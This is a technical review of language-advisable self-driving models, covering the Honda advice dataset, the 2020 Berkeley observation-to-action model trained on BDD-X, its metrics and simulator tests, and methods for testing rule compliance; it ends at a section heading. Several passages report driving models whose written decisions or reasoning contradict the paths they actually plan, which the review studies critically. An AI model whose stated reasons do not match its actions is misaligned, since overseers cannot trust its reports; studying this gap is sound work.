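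Some stimulus-driven advice includes the driver's action, even though it is supposed to describe only the scene. One attention description in HAD is "Pedestrians are crossing the street while he is turning". "Stop" and "turn" are both among the twenty most frequent words in this kind of advice. Even a sentence that mentions no action can hint at one, because annotators choose what to mention. If they tend to mention pedestrians the driver brakes for and leave out those she drives past, the word "pedestrian" becomes a sign that she is about to brake.

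Early information is sometimes realistic. *Instructions Before Actions* (Martinez-Sanchez and Greer, 2026) describes recordings in which a passenger first mentioned a manoeuvre a median of 22.8 seconds before the driver completed it, which is longer than a typical HAD clip. A passenger who knows the route can say "turn left" that far ahead. But nobody can know that a pedestrian will step off the kerb 15 seconds from now, and some stimulus-driven advice in HAD may include that kind of foreknowledge.

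Martinez-Sanchez and Greer state the problem formally. Let A be the driver's action, S the scene beforehand and L′ a label that someone writes after the drive. Then

$$P(A \mid \mathrm{do}(L' = \ell), S) = P(A \mid S)$$

but in general

$$P(A \mid L' = \ell, S) \neq P(A \mid S)$$

The "do" in the first line means that someone sets the label to ℓ rather than observing it. Suppose half of all drivers turn left at some junction. If a researcher picks recordings at random and changes their labels to "turn left", still only half of those drivers turned left, because the drives are already over. But if annotators label the recordings accurately, every driver labeled "turn left" did turn left, so the label predicts the action perfectly even though it had no effect on it.

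The advice in the Honda advice dataset (HAD) always agrees with what the driver did. A network can still learn from such labels to turn left on request, but lower errors on HAD can't show whether it learned to follow the advice or to use it as a summary of the clip, because both lead to the same prediction. Even when an instruction comes before the action, that doesn't prove it caused the action, since the driver may have planned to turn anyway.

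The results with the advice withheld are better evidence, because the network can't get the answer from the advice. The speed error was then 3.55 km/h, and the internalising penalty reduced it to 3.36, which recovered about 70% of the accuracy lost by removing the advice. Both errors were lower than the baseline's 3.98, so training with advice does seem to have improved the network's speed predictions. It didn't improve steering, where both networks had slightly larger median errors than the baseline.

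Even here, the advice may not explain all of the improvement, because the advised network also had extra components and a different training procedure. The researchers could have tested this by training another network on shuffled advice, with each sentence attached to the wrong clip. If that network had also reached about 3.5 km/h, the meaning of the advice could not have caused the improvement. They report no such test. They also report no repeated training runs, which would show whether the difference of 0.19 km/h is larger than chance variation.

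Later researchers have added some of the missing controls. Roy and colleagues gave driving models the same scene with the correct instruction, with no instruction, with one from an unrelated clip, and with one that asked for different behaviour, such as a lane change to the other side. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer trained four models on drives guided by a navigation app, and the models' path errors fell by 23% to 59% on separate drives where a passenger gave instructions. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers removed the passenger's instructions. The instructions made almost no difference to one trained model, Alpamayo 1.5, whose average error was 0.775 metres with them and 0.772 metres without them.

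Hindsight annotation is still common because it is a practical way to add language to existing recordings. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that their annotators' explanations were often an observer's rationalisations, but asking drivers for their own reasons has difficulties too. For the doScenes dataset, which *Vision and Language* (2026) uses to guide a motion planner, annotators ask what a passenger would have said to cause the recorded motion. Even when instructions are written with the motion already known, the benefit can be small. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez, Roy and Greer, 2026) reports that well-phrased doScenes instructions reduced average path error by up to 5.1% once extreme failures were removed. HAD's sentences have also been reused in *GenAD* (2024), which presents a model that predicts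 driving video and paraphrases the sentences into commands for the model's training data.

A direct comparison would train the same model on the same videos, once with instructions given before the action and once with labels written after it. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer have collected both for their recordings, with four people writing the later labels, but have not yet reported the result. The wording may matter as well as the timing. For manoeuvres announced by both their passenger and Google Maps, the passenger used words such as "right here" 44% of the time and almost never named the road, while Google Maps named it 93% of the time. HAD's tidy imperatives may also differ from the way a passenger speaks.

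### From a clip to a rule

Kim and colleagues had longer-lasting advice in mind. They expected people to give much of it before or at the start of a ride. Their examples include "look out for pedestrians" and, for a passenger who gets carsick, "drive gently". HAD can't show whether the network would handle such advice, because each sentence is paired with a clip that it describes. If "slow down for the school bus" appears only with clips in which the driver slowed for a school bus, the network never has to retain the instruction on a street without one. It could slow down whenever it receives the sentence, even when there is no bus, and training would not penalise it. HAD therefore provides almost no opportunities to measure false activation, in the sense used in the wet-road example.

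Research on language models suggests that general advice may also be better training material. *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used context distillation to teach small models to translate logic problems into formulas. In each run, the teacher saw either the correct formula for each problem or one short instruction that applied to all of them, such as how to write "either, or". On datasets the students had not trained on, the general instruction worked better in seven of eight experiments, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Logic problems are very different from driving, and these instructions targeted mistakes that the researchers had already found. Still, HAD's action descriptions are more like the correct formulas than the general instruction, since each one gives the correct behaviour for a single clip.

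The researchers concluded that their design was most appropriate for "turn-by-turn (short duration) advice", because the clips were short and each piece of advice stayed in effect throughout its clip. They left long-term rules, and advice for a whole ride such as "gentle" or "fast", to later work. Their internalising penalty had made the network attend to some of the right things without being given advice, but the network had no way to store an instruction like "if the road is wet, slow down" and apply it only on wet roads. Kim and colleagues attempted this in 2020 with a network that generates a description of the scene for its own use.

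## The Berkeley observation-to-action model: how driving rules were learned

The 2019 network could use a sentence about the road only if a person supplied one. In 2020, Kim and colleagues trained a network to produce the sentence itself, turn it into a command such as "slow down", and drive according to that command. They had in mind new drivers, who study the rules as well as practise on the road, whereas most self-driving systems learn only from practice. Jinkyu Kim's doctoral thesis, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, adds that the group's earlier networks depended on particular objects in the image, which made them brittle in situations unlike their training data. A 2021 journal version by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, *Toward explainable and advisable model for self-driving cars*, presents the same approach and shares authors with each of the 2018, 2019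 and 2020 papers.

### From an image to a path

The system resizes each camera frame to 144 by 256 pixels, and four components then process it.

The object-centred visual encoder builds on DeepLab v3, a network that assigns every pixel a category such as road, car or snow. Kim and colleagues used a version already trained on street photographs and kept its internal features, which form a grid of 18 by 32 regions with 256 numbers for each region. Another ready-made network, Mask R-CNN, outlines individual objects, and the encoder averages the features within each outline. If a parked car covers four regions with values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 for some feature, all four become 0.6. The controller can then attend equally to every part of the car, which makes its attention easier to interpret.

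A wet road is a hard case for this encoder. Water on asphalt has no outline, and DeepLab learned to label both wet and dry asphalt as "road", so nothing in that training rewarded features that distinguish them. The researchers also did not update the encoder when they trained the other parts together. Its features presumably still carry some trace of the water, or of the weather around it, because the trained model produced observations that began "the road is wet".

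The observation generator produces these sentences. For each frame, it sums the features of all regions, weighted by the controller's attention, into a single list of 256 numbers. It then combines the lists from recent frames and outputs a sentence word by word. Summing discards the grid, so the generator gets no direct information about where in the image something was. The researchers adapted the generator from their 2018 explanation network, which predicted the driving and then produced a reason for it. The 2020 model produces the reason first, and the driving is supposed to follow from it.

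The observation-to-action module contains the rules. It consists of two LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time. One condenses the observation into a list of numbers, and the other turns the list into an action sentence. For observations that began "the road is wet", the action sentence began "the car maintains slow speed", whereas the paper's opening example has "slow down". A car already moving slowly can maintain a slow speed without changing its speed, but it has to decelerate to slow down, so a tester would need a different predicate for each wording.

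Finally, the vehicle controller encodes the action sentence as 256 numbers and multiplies the image features by them, as the 2019 network did with advice. It weights the image regions by attention, takes in the car's current speed, and predicts a speed and six points along a path, one for every half second of the next three seconds. Other software converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. A car holding 10 metres per second would have its sixth point 30 metres ahead, or 25.5 metres ahead if it braked gently at 1 metre per second squared. In this example, the wet-road rule's only effect is to pull the points back by up to 4.5 metres. The version the researchers tested also builds on a model that receives one of four navigation commands (lane following, turning, merging or parking), so the sentence doesn't have to convey the route.

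This arrangement is circular because the observation depends on the controller's attention, which depends on the action command, which depends on the observation. A "t+1" label in the paper's diagram suggests that each command reaches the controller one moment later. If so, the last command affects which parts of the scene the next observation can describe. A mistaken "the car is driving forward" command could then prolong the mistake by drawing attention away from whatever the car should have stopped for. Kim and colleagues don't examine this possibility.

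### BDD-X, the source of the rules

This model's pairs of conditions and actions come from the Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation dataset (BDD-X), not from rules written by an instructor. Kim and colleagues built BDD-X in 2018 to train their explanation network. It contains 6,984 dashboard-camera videos of about 40 seconds each, 77 hours in all, with more than 26,000 annotated actions.

The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers selected people who knew US driving rules and had passed a qualification test, and asked them to imagine being a driving instructor. Workers could pause and rewind the video. They marked when each action began and ended, then typed what the driver was doing and, separately, why. BDD-X therefore links each action to a reason, unlike the Honda dataset. For the 2020 model, the researchers used the reasons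 as observations and the descriptions as action commands.

| Reason, used as the observation | Description, used as the command | The pair read as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| "because it's entering a school crossing zone" | "The car slows down" | Slow down when entering a school crossing zone |
| "to avoid a large pothole on the right" | "The car pulls over to the left side of the street" | Pull over to the left for a large pothole on the right |
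| "because the school bus in front of it is stopping" | "The car is moving into the left lane" | Move into the left lane when a school bus ahead is stopping |

The school bus pair is a reasonable account of one drive, but a car that applied it as a general rule might pass a bus while children were getting off. The researchers note in their 2020 paper that a school bus with flashing lights usually means that a vehicle should pull over and remain stopped. The worker didn't mention the lights and didn't need to, because the task was to explain what this driver did.

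Every pair in BDD-X explains a single event, and the worker who wrote it did not assert that the driver acted correctly or that anyone should do the same next time. Nobody set these explanations as rules, although Kim and colleagues describe their training data as "observation-action rules that the user expects the vehicle to follow". The description and reason together average only 13.8 words in a version of the dataset that *X-Blocks* (2026) analysed, so there is little room for exceptions.

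Workers also had no reason to mention a condition unless it explained an action. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) points out this effect in BDD-OIA, a related dataset with fixed categories instead of free text. For example, two of its images show pedestrians, but only the one in which they caused the car to stop is labeled "pedestrian". If BDD-X has the same bias, the observation generator learns to mention pedestrians mainly in scenes where drivers stopped for them. Part of the decision to stop then takes place in the generator, before the rule module receives any input. The rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" would look very reliable, because the generator rarely mentions pedestrians whom drivers passed.

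The workers' reasons depended on the individual video as well as the type of action. When two workers gave identical descriptions of the same event, their reasons scored 201 on CIDEr, a measure of shared wording. A reason borrowed from another video with the same description scored 137. This still-high score suggests that a reason can be guessed fairly well from the action alone. For example, if a car has stopped, "because the light is red" is a good guess.

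Drivers can give reasons for their actions that an observer would miss. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations of 2,050 events from 35 experienced drivers in Brisbane, including five licensed instructors, as they drove or watched a replay. In one example, a driver slows for an amber light partly because a car close behind might not stop in time. A BDD-X worker could not have known this from a forward-facing camera. The researchers also asked drivers why they had not done something expected, such as slowing down, and those answers could help show where a rule stops applying. Like BDD-X, though, NARRATE explains events after they happen and contains no instructions for future drives.

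### What training rewards

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. The 2020 model has three. For the observation generator, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{obs} = -\sum_k \log p(o_k \mid o_{k-1}, g_k)$$

where o with subscript k is the k-th word of the worker's reason and g is the generator's summary of recent frames. The loss is low when the generator gives a high probability to the words that the worker used. If it gives "wet" a probability of 0.8 at the right place in the sentence, that word adds 0.22 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30.

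The rule module has a similar loss for the words of the action description:

$$\mathcal{L}_{obs2act} = -\sum_m \log p(a_m \mid a_{m-1}, \{o_1, \dots, o_K\})$$

Here a_m is the m-th word of the description, and the o's are all the words of the observation. The formula contains no image, so the rule module works from text alone.

The controller's loss compares its predictions with what the human driver did:

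$$\mathcal{L}_{ctl} = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lambda_j \lVert p_{t,j} - \hat{p}_{t,j} \rVert^2 + \lambda_0 (v_t - \hat{v}_t)^2\right)$$

T is the number of moments, N is the six points, p is a point on the driver's path and v is the driver's speed. The hats mark the model's predictions. Each weight λ is smaller where the quantity varies more, which keeps the distant points from dominating. Kim, Moon and colleagues reconstructed the drivers' paths from recorded speed and direction, according to the supplemental material to the 2020 paper. They dropped videos with missing or invalid measurements, which left 6,387 videos.

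The total loss is the sum of the three, none of which measures whether the car obeys a rule. If a worker wrote that the car was going slowly because the road was wet, the controller learns to associate those words with whatever speed the driver chose. This gives a vague command a usable meaning without anyone having to specify in advance what speed counts as slow. But if drivers on wet roads were going too fast, the controller will learn to treat their speed as slow.

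The paper gives two accounts of how the parts are trained, which may be compatible. It states that the rules are learned "separately from our vehicle controller and textual observation generator" and could come from different datasets, then shortly afterwards that the summed loss trains the "entire driving model end-to-end". The rule module outputs words, and selecting a word is a discrete choice, which prevents ordinary gradient training from using the controller's errors to correct the module. Kim and colleagues mention no technique for getting round this. Without one, minimising the summed loss has the same effect on the rule module as training it alone on the same sentences. "End-to-end" would then mainly describe the observation generator and the controller, which share features.

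If the rule module trains separately, a supervisor could revise the rules with new text without changing the driving skills. If the controller's errors reach the module, training could change a rule's output to whatever wording best predicts the recorded path, even if it differs from what the supervisor wrote.

### What makes the rules soft

Kim and colleagues call the result a "soft condition-action rule". An ordinary program would store "if the road is wet, slow down" as a line of code that either applies or doesn't. The rule module stores weights, from which it calculates how probable each action sentence is, given the observation sentence:

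$$P(a \mid o) = \prod_m p(a_m \mid a_{m-1}, o)$$

Training moves these probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, so the soft rule approximates how often the driver took each action rather than what the instructor's rule requires each time. Suppose the driver slowed in 45 of 100 training pairs with the observation "the road is wet" and drove on normally in the other 55. A well-trained module will give the two actions probabilities of about 0.45 and 0.55. If it always outputs the more probable sentence, it will command normal driving on every wet road.

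Soft rules may still work when paraphrased, which is an advantage over a program that matches exact words. If "the road is wet" and "the street is slippery" appear with similar actions in training, the module can learn to encode them similarly, while an exact-match program would miss one of them. But because the module started from random weights and the reasons in the BDD-X training videos use only 1,668 different words, any other word is meaningless to it unless a supervisor adds training text that contains it. The module may also confuse sentences that differ by one important word, such as "the road is wet" and "the road is not wet". The researchers report no test with paraphrases or negations.

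The model can also overlook rare conditions in favor of common ones. In the BDD-X reasons, Kim and colleagues counted 7,486 uses of "traffic" and 6,116 of "light", but only 649 of "pedestrian". None of the thirty most common words refers to rain, snow or a wet surface, so any word for these conditions appears at most 490 times. This imbalance affects the observation generator before it affects the rule module. On a wet street with light traffic, both "traffic is moving freely" and "the road is wet" are true, but the generator outputs one sentence at a time. If it gives the traffic sentence a probability of 0.6 and the wet-road sentence 0.4, the module receives the traffic sentence and commands the car to drive forward, without using its wet-road rule, even if that rule is perfect.

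In the 2020 paper, the researchers call the explanations from earlier networks "shallow" because they mention common objects and omit less common ones that may matter more, such as construction cones. The new generator learned from the same dataset in much the same way, so it probably shares this weakness to some degree.

A misread scene can also trigger the wrong rule. If the generator outputs "the light is green" at a red light, a correct rule module will send the controller an instruction to go. An engineer who reads the intermediate text afterwards can see that the observation was wrong and the rule was right. A trained network that produces no such text leaves no comparable record to check.

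Adding a rule requires new training pairs. For "if you see a child's toy on the sidewalk, slow down", a supervisor could write the pair in many different wordings, since one new pair among 26,000 would hardly change the weights, and retrain the rule module on text alone, assuming that it does train separately. The observation generator would also need videos annotated with toys on the sidewalk, or it would never produce the condition. The controller probably wouldn't need new data, since BDD-X has thousands of examples of slowing. Removing a rule is no easier, because the rules aren't stored as separate lines that can be deleted. Kim and colleagues neither added nor removed a rule in their experiments. They suggest that the module could keep learning during use, through reinforcement learning with automatic scores as the reward, but they did not test this.

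### Whether the controller uses the command

In BDD-X, the command always describes what the driver did in that scene, so the controller could learn to respond to the scene alone and ignore the command. Even a correct command would then have no effect.

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) found this problem in MindDrive, a much newer driving model that outputs a decision in words and a path. The stated decision about speed contradicted the planned path in 83.5% of frames. When they forced a different decision, the path followed it in only 27% to 30% of frames.

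They addressed this by training the planner on several decisions for the same scene. For each recorded drive, a program generated alternative versions in which the car stopped, slowed, kept its speed or accelerated, leaving out any that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The planner had to produce a different path for each decision, so it could no longer choose a path from the scene alone. The trained model followed a forced decision in at least 99% of frames. When the researchers trained it without the alternatives, contradictions between decision and path rose from 2% to 25%.

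The 2020 controller also learned from one command per scene, so it too could have learned to ignore the command. The percentages don't apply to it, because its design is very different from MindDrive's. Multiplying the image features by the encoded command does not guarantee that the command affects the driving, because the controller could learn to encode "stops" and "drives forward" almost identically.

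Zhang and colleagues also showed that hand-written rules can replace a soft rule at this point in a model. They replaced the language model's decision with two such rules, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions, and the same planner carried them out without retraining. With these rules, the driving score on ten simulated routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57. The model's plans agreed with its decisions, but the car's actual motion differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames because the model kept replanning as it drove.

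### Switches for short-term advice

The 2020 model can also take advice during a drive. Kim and colleagues included two multiplexers, switches that pass on one of several inputs. At the first, a person can replace the generated observation with a sentence such as "there are construction cones", which the rule module turns into a command. At the second, a person can replace the command itself, for example with "turn left". These two inputs correspond, respectively, to the stimulus-driven and goal-oriented advice of 2019.

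The switch passes on only one input, so advice replaces whatever the model would have used. If a passenger mentions a cyclist just as the generator outputs "the light is red", the rule module receives the remark about the cyclist but not the statement about the light. A human driver would keep both in mind.

The switches also help locate faults. If a car runs a red light on its own but stops when someone supplies "the light is red", the rule module and controller can handle the situation, and the fault probably lies in the observation. The researchers gave this kind of advice in their simulator trials, supplying "the light is red" and "there is a stop sign", so the car no longer had to notice the light or the sign for itself.

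## The Berkeley observation-to-action model: what its tests measured

Kim and colleagues tested their 2020 model in four ways. They compared its predicted paths with those of human drivers, compared its sentences with those of annotators, drove it in the CARLA simulator, and asked 20 people how much they trusted it. They concluded that it matched or outperformed earlier models and could increase users' trust. They did not design any of these tests to measure how often the car followed a rule, although the simulator trials come close for red lights.

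### Distance from the human driver's path

The researchers compared each model's six-point, three-second path with the human driver's. The table gives the median average displacement error (ADE) in metres, with the first and third quartiles in brackets.

| Model | Without the car's speed as input | With the car's speed as input |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete navigation commands | 2.28 (0.89–4.56) | 1.35 (0.66–2.76) |
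| Plain-language commands, as in 2019 | 2.11 (0.84–4.86) | 1.35 (0.42–2.94) |
| Discrete commands plus the rule module | 2.14 (0.93–4.57) | 0.81 (0.45–1.61) |
| Full model, with the object-centred encoder | 1.93 (1.03–4.26) | 0.65 (0.46–1.43) |

When the controller received the car's speed as input, adding the rule module cut the median error by 40%, and the new encoder cut it by a further 20%. Without the speed, the rule module cut the median error by only 0.14 metres, and plain-language commands did slightly better. The plain-language baseline may have had an easier task, because that 2019 method needs a person's input during the test.

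The rule module helped much more when the controller knew the car's speed, possibly because a controller without that information makes large errors by misjudging how fast the car is going. Once the controller has the speed, more of the remaining error would come from braking and accelerating, which commands like "slow down" address. But the researchers report no repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be chance.

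The speed reading helped more than the rule module did, reducing the full model's error from 1.93 to 0.65 metres. A model can predict a car's position three seconds ahead well from its current speed, even without using information about the road. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that removing a planner's view of the scene barely changed its displacement and collision scores on the widely used nuScenes recordings.

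The improvement credited to the rule module may not come from rules either. Adding the module also added the observation generator, which shares its visual features with the controller. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower error to this sharing, which encourages the model to attend to stop signs, traffic lights and pedestrians. If they are right, learning to describe the scene improved the driving, and the step from observation to command might have contributed nothing. They could have tested this by training the generator as before but disconnecting the command from the controller, but they report no such experiment.

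Even a large and genuine improvement in ADE would say little about compliance. Consider a car that should be standing still at a stop line, as the human driver did. If the model predicts a slow roll at 1 metre per second, its six points lie between 0.5 and 3 metres too far forward, and the error is

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 + 2.5 + 3}{6} = 1.75 \text{ m}$$

The car has failed to stop, but its error of 1.75 metres is smaller than the full model's median error without speed input. The error would be the same if the human had rolled over the line and the model had stopped.

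A learned controller could realistically make the mistake of slowing down without stopping. In *AutoMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) added a red light to a recorded scene. The model under test slowed down, but the people judging it expected a full stop. They explain that models of this kind rarely output a speed of zero because of biases in their training data.

Reporting the median makes such failures even harder to see. Suppose the model rolls through instead of stopping on one clip in fifty and has an error of 0.65 metres on each of the others. The median is 0.65 metres whether the car stops, rolls through slowly or crosses the line at full speed. The slow roll would raise the mean by only about 2 centimetres. One in fifty is a plausible share of clips for a wet-road rule, given how rarely the BDD-X explanations mention rain, snow or a wet surface. A model could therefore ignore water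 on the road every time and keep nearly the same median error.

More recent work shows that a plan can be close to the human path and still lead to a crash. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) ran a driving model called VaVAM in simulated scenes built from real recordings. The median distance between its plans and the human path was 1.2 metres in episodes that ended in a collision and 2.0 metres in episodes it completed. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different situations, but the 0.8-metre gap is larger than the improvement from 1.35 to 0.65 metres in the table. When the researchers smoothed the middle of each plan, VaVAM's driving score rose from 23.1 to 39.6, although the plans' distance from the human path changed by only about 3 centimetres.

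*Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, reports a similar mismatch. Among a group of related variants, longer training on recordings gave the lowest displacement error but also added the most scenes that the car failed through its own fault.

### Agreement with the annotators' sentences

Kim and colleagues used four standard measures to compare the model's sentences with those the BDD-X annotators had written. One of them, BLEU-4, counts shared words and shared runs of two to four words, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The new model's observations scored 11.7, compared with 7.28 for the group's 2018 explanation network and 9.90 for a transformer-based captioning model. Its commands scored 42.6, compared with 32.3 for the 2018 network. The new model also scored best on the other three measures.

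These scores reward familiar wording, and a sentence can have familiar wording and still be dangerously wrong. Suppose an annotator wrote "because the light is red" and the model outputs "because the light is green". Four of its five words match, as do three of its four two-word runs, two of its three three-word runs and one of its two four-word runs. BLEU-4 combines these as a geometric mean:

$$\left(\frac{4}{5} \cdot \frac{3}{4} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.67$$

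The score is 67 out of 100 for an observation that would send the car through a red light. "Since the signal has turned red" would be correct, but on its own it would score zero because it shares no two consecutive words with the annotator's sentence. A low score like 11.7 therefore doesn't mean that most of the observations were false. The commands probably scored so much higher because "the car is stopped" describes many clips, while annotators could give several true reasons for the same stop.

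The scores leave out the model's own driving, which is the bigger problem for checking compliance. The command score compares the model's command with a description of what the human driver did. In the rolling-stop example, the model could output "the car is stopped", match the annotator's description word for word, and still plan a path over the line.

Scoring the two sentences separately also reveals little about the rule that connects them. At a red light, the model might wrongly observe that the car in front has stopped and still produce the right command. Kim and colleagues' chart of the 100 most common observation-command pairs comes closest to showing the rules themselves. In it, they found a link between a wet road and a slow speed, which shows that the module can connect those phrases but not how fast the car then went.

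In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) note that researchers still tend to score text and paths separately. They tested the connection in four newer models by editing each model's written reasoning and measuring how far its path moved. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They compared the result with the movement caused by blanking the cameras.

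The model Alpamayo-1.5 responded most consistently to changes in the meaning of its reasoning, but even the most effective edit moved its path only 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler generally had more effect than changing its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction the model had stated. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because the check covers only which side the path ends on, and a slight nudge to the left on a road that bends right would count as a mismatch. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, even though reversing the decision in its text had little effect on its path. Its text and path probably agreed because both depended on the same scene and instructions.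 The 2020 model's commands and paths could agree for the same reason.

### Stops in the simulator

The researchers tested the model, which they had trained on real dashboard videos, in the CARLA simulator. The main paper lists three scenarios: a red light, a red light in heavy rain, and a stop marking on the road. The model failed to stop in the second and third. When the researchers supplied "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", the failure rate dropped. They show the drop in a bar chart but don't state the percentages or the number of runs in the text.

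With so few runs, advice can appear to help by chance. If advice made no difference and 5 of 20 runs failed, at least four of the five failures would still occur in the runs without advice about 15% of the time, assuming ten runs with advice and ten without.

In their supplement, Kim and colleagues list a fourth scenario, in which a pedestrian crosses illegally and the advice is "there is a pedestrian crossing". They report no failure rate for it in the paper or the supplement. The result would have been informative because far fewer BDD-X explanations mention pedestrians than traffic lights.

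The advice in these trials was short-term, and nobody taught the model a new rule between the runs with and without advice. Because the advice sentence replaced the model's own observation, the trials tested whether the rule module and controller could respond to a correct description. The lower failure rate suggests that they sometimes could. To show that the sentence's meaning mattered, the researchers would also have needed runs with an irrelevant sentence and runs with "the light is red" at a green light.

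The runs without advice are more informative about long-term rules. Drivers in BDD-X often stop at red lights, so "if the light is red, stop" is one of the rules the model had the best chance of learning. The failure rate without advice is the share of red lights at which it didn't stop. The researchers write that in heavy rain it "fails to stop", which could mean sometimes or always. However, the scenarios contain no green lights, so a car that stopped at every traffic light would have passed.

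The cause of the failures is also unclear. Rain may have hidden the light, or CARLA's artificial rain may have looked too different from the rain in the training videos. The observations the model wrote could have helped settle this, but the researchers don't report them.

### Trust and acknowledgement

For the user study, Kim and colleagues recruited 20 people online who knew US driving rules and divided them into two groups of ten. Group A watched only the car's behaviour. Group B watched it with attention maps and written explanations, and also watched the car before and after it received advice. Each of the three conditions therefore had ten responses. Participants explained why they thought the system had failed, rated their confidence in that explanation, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

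Trust was slightly higher with explanations than without them. It rose further after advice, and the researchers call that increase significant but give no statistical test. With ten people per condition, one person who answers 5 instead of 1 raises the average by 0.4 points. The comparison between explanations and no explanations is especially weak because it involves different people, and Group B may have been more trusting to begin with.

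Measuring the effect of advice avoids that problem, since the same ten people rated the car with explanations alone and with advice. But they had watched the car fail and then succeed after someone helped it, so they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to hear. They were also judging a car that drove better. A fairer comparison would have shown Group A the same successful stop without mentioning advice. If their trust had risen as much, the improvement would have come from seeing the car stop. The researchers also asked how far the system had improved with advice, which suggests that it had.

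Trust in a car can rise without any change in its compliance. A car that runs red lights in the rain until a passenger speaks up will run them again when the passenger is asleep. Someone who understood this might reasonably trust the car less after the demonstration.

Kim and colleagues paired advice with explanations to give the instructor some sign that the learner has taken in a rule. They argue that showing the controller's internal state gives the user "an acknowledgement that the system is following advice". A passenger who reads "the road is wet" and "slow down" at least learns that the model has detected the condition and produced the right command. If the display shows only light traffic, the passenger is warned early that the rule may not apply.

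That argument requires the displayed reason to be the one that influenced the car. Kim's thesis, *Explainable and Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles*, distinguishes between introspective explanations, which come from the controller's own processing, and rationalisations, which are constructed from its output. The 2020 model writes its observation before it predicts a path, so the observation can influence the driving, but Manalu and colleagues' results show that this order doesn't ensure that it does.

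The attention maps have a similar limitation. The full model gave the most total attention to the road, the car itself and pedestrian areas, while an older model gave the most to buildings, the road and the sky. This is an improvement, but large regions can have high totals just because they cover more of the image. The maps also don't show whether attention affects the driving, since a car can attend to a wet road without slowing down.

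A better test for users is whether an explanation helps them predict what the car will do next. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Their system, CW-Net, makes a car's planner base its decisions on concepts people can read, such as "close to cyclist". On a real self-driving car, the explanations helped a safety driver predict the car's behaviour.

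MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a car that kept stopping for a cyclist, which led the driver to assume that it had detected the cyclist. The explanations showed that the planner had not detected the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. Emergency braking had stopped the car each time. The car had appeared to follow the rule "stop for cyclists", and the explanations were useful because they gave the driver a reason to trust the car less.

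### How to test a stated rule

To measure compliance with the wet-road rule, Kim and colleagues could have shown the model the same scene with dry and wet roads and compared its predicted speeds. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for such tests. A tester writes an if-then rule in plain English, for example that the car should slow by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The tool then adds a pedestrian to a photograph and checks whether a driving model's predicted speed falls by at least that much. With seven rules and 942 photographs, the tool generated 3,846 altered images and flagged 2,184, 1,314 and 941 abnormal predictions from the three driving models tested.

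Liang and colleagues later used language models to extract such tests from German and Californian traffic rules, and reported violation rates between 9% and 28% for six driving models. The method was hard to automate. Fewer than half of the altered scenes passed the automatic checks, mostly because the editing software had not made the intended change. When 15 licensed drivers reviewed a sample of the valid scenes, they agreed with the tool in 66% of cases. In one disagreement, the tool flagged a model for not slowing down in snow, but the drivers considered the speed safe.

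For the 2020 model, changing the road is only half of the test. The model also imitates human drivers, who may slow on wet roads anyway, so the researchers would need to train a second copy without the wet-road rule. Suppose the two copies predicted these average speeds, in metres per second:

| | Dry road | Wet road | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 10.0 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| With the rule | 10.0 | 8.5 | −1.5 |

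Both copies slow down, but the rule accounts for only 1.0 of the 1.5 metres per second. If the copy with the rule had also predicted 8.5 metres per second on the dry road, it would have learned to drive slowly everywhere. The compliance rate would be the share of wet scenes with a large enough reduction in speed.

The researchers could also use the model's intermediate sentences to locate the failures. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) propose checking each step of a driving model's reasoning, from the scene to a description, a justification, a decision and a path. They compared two versions of the Alpamayo model on 200 scenes and found that further training often reduced path error even where the written reasoning had not improved.

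Such checks on the 2020 model might show that its output mentions the water in 60 of 100 wet scenes, that it commands a slow speed in 54 of those 60, and that the car slows in 40 of those 54. Its compliance rate through the rule would be 40%. Most of the failures would come from not detecting the water, which rewriting the rule would do little to fix.

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all of these checks and still choose its path on some other basis. A controller that slows whenever the asphalt looks dark and glossy would appear to obey the command "slow down" on wet roads. To tell whether it is following the command, a tester would have to replace the command with "drive forward" in the same wet scene and see whether the car speeds up.

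## μDrive and LLaDA: rules that people can change without retraining

To change a rule in the 2020 Berkeley model, a supervisor would have to write new training text and retrain at least the rule module. Two systems from 2024 avoid this by keeping the rules outside the driving model. In μDrive, users write rules as short programs that change the settings of the car's planner. In LLaDA, a language model looks up a passage in the local driver's handbook and revises the car's plan to fit it.

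### A rule as code

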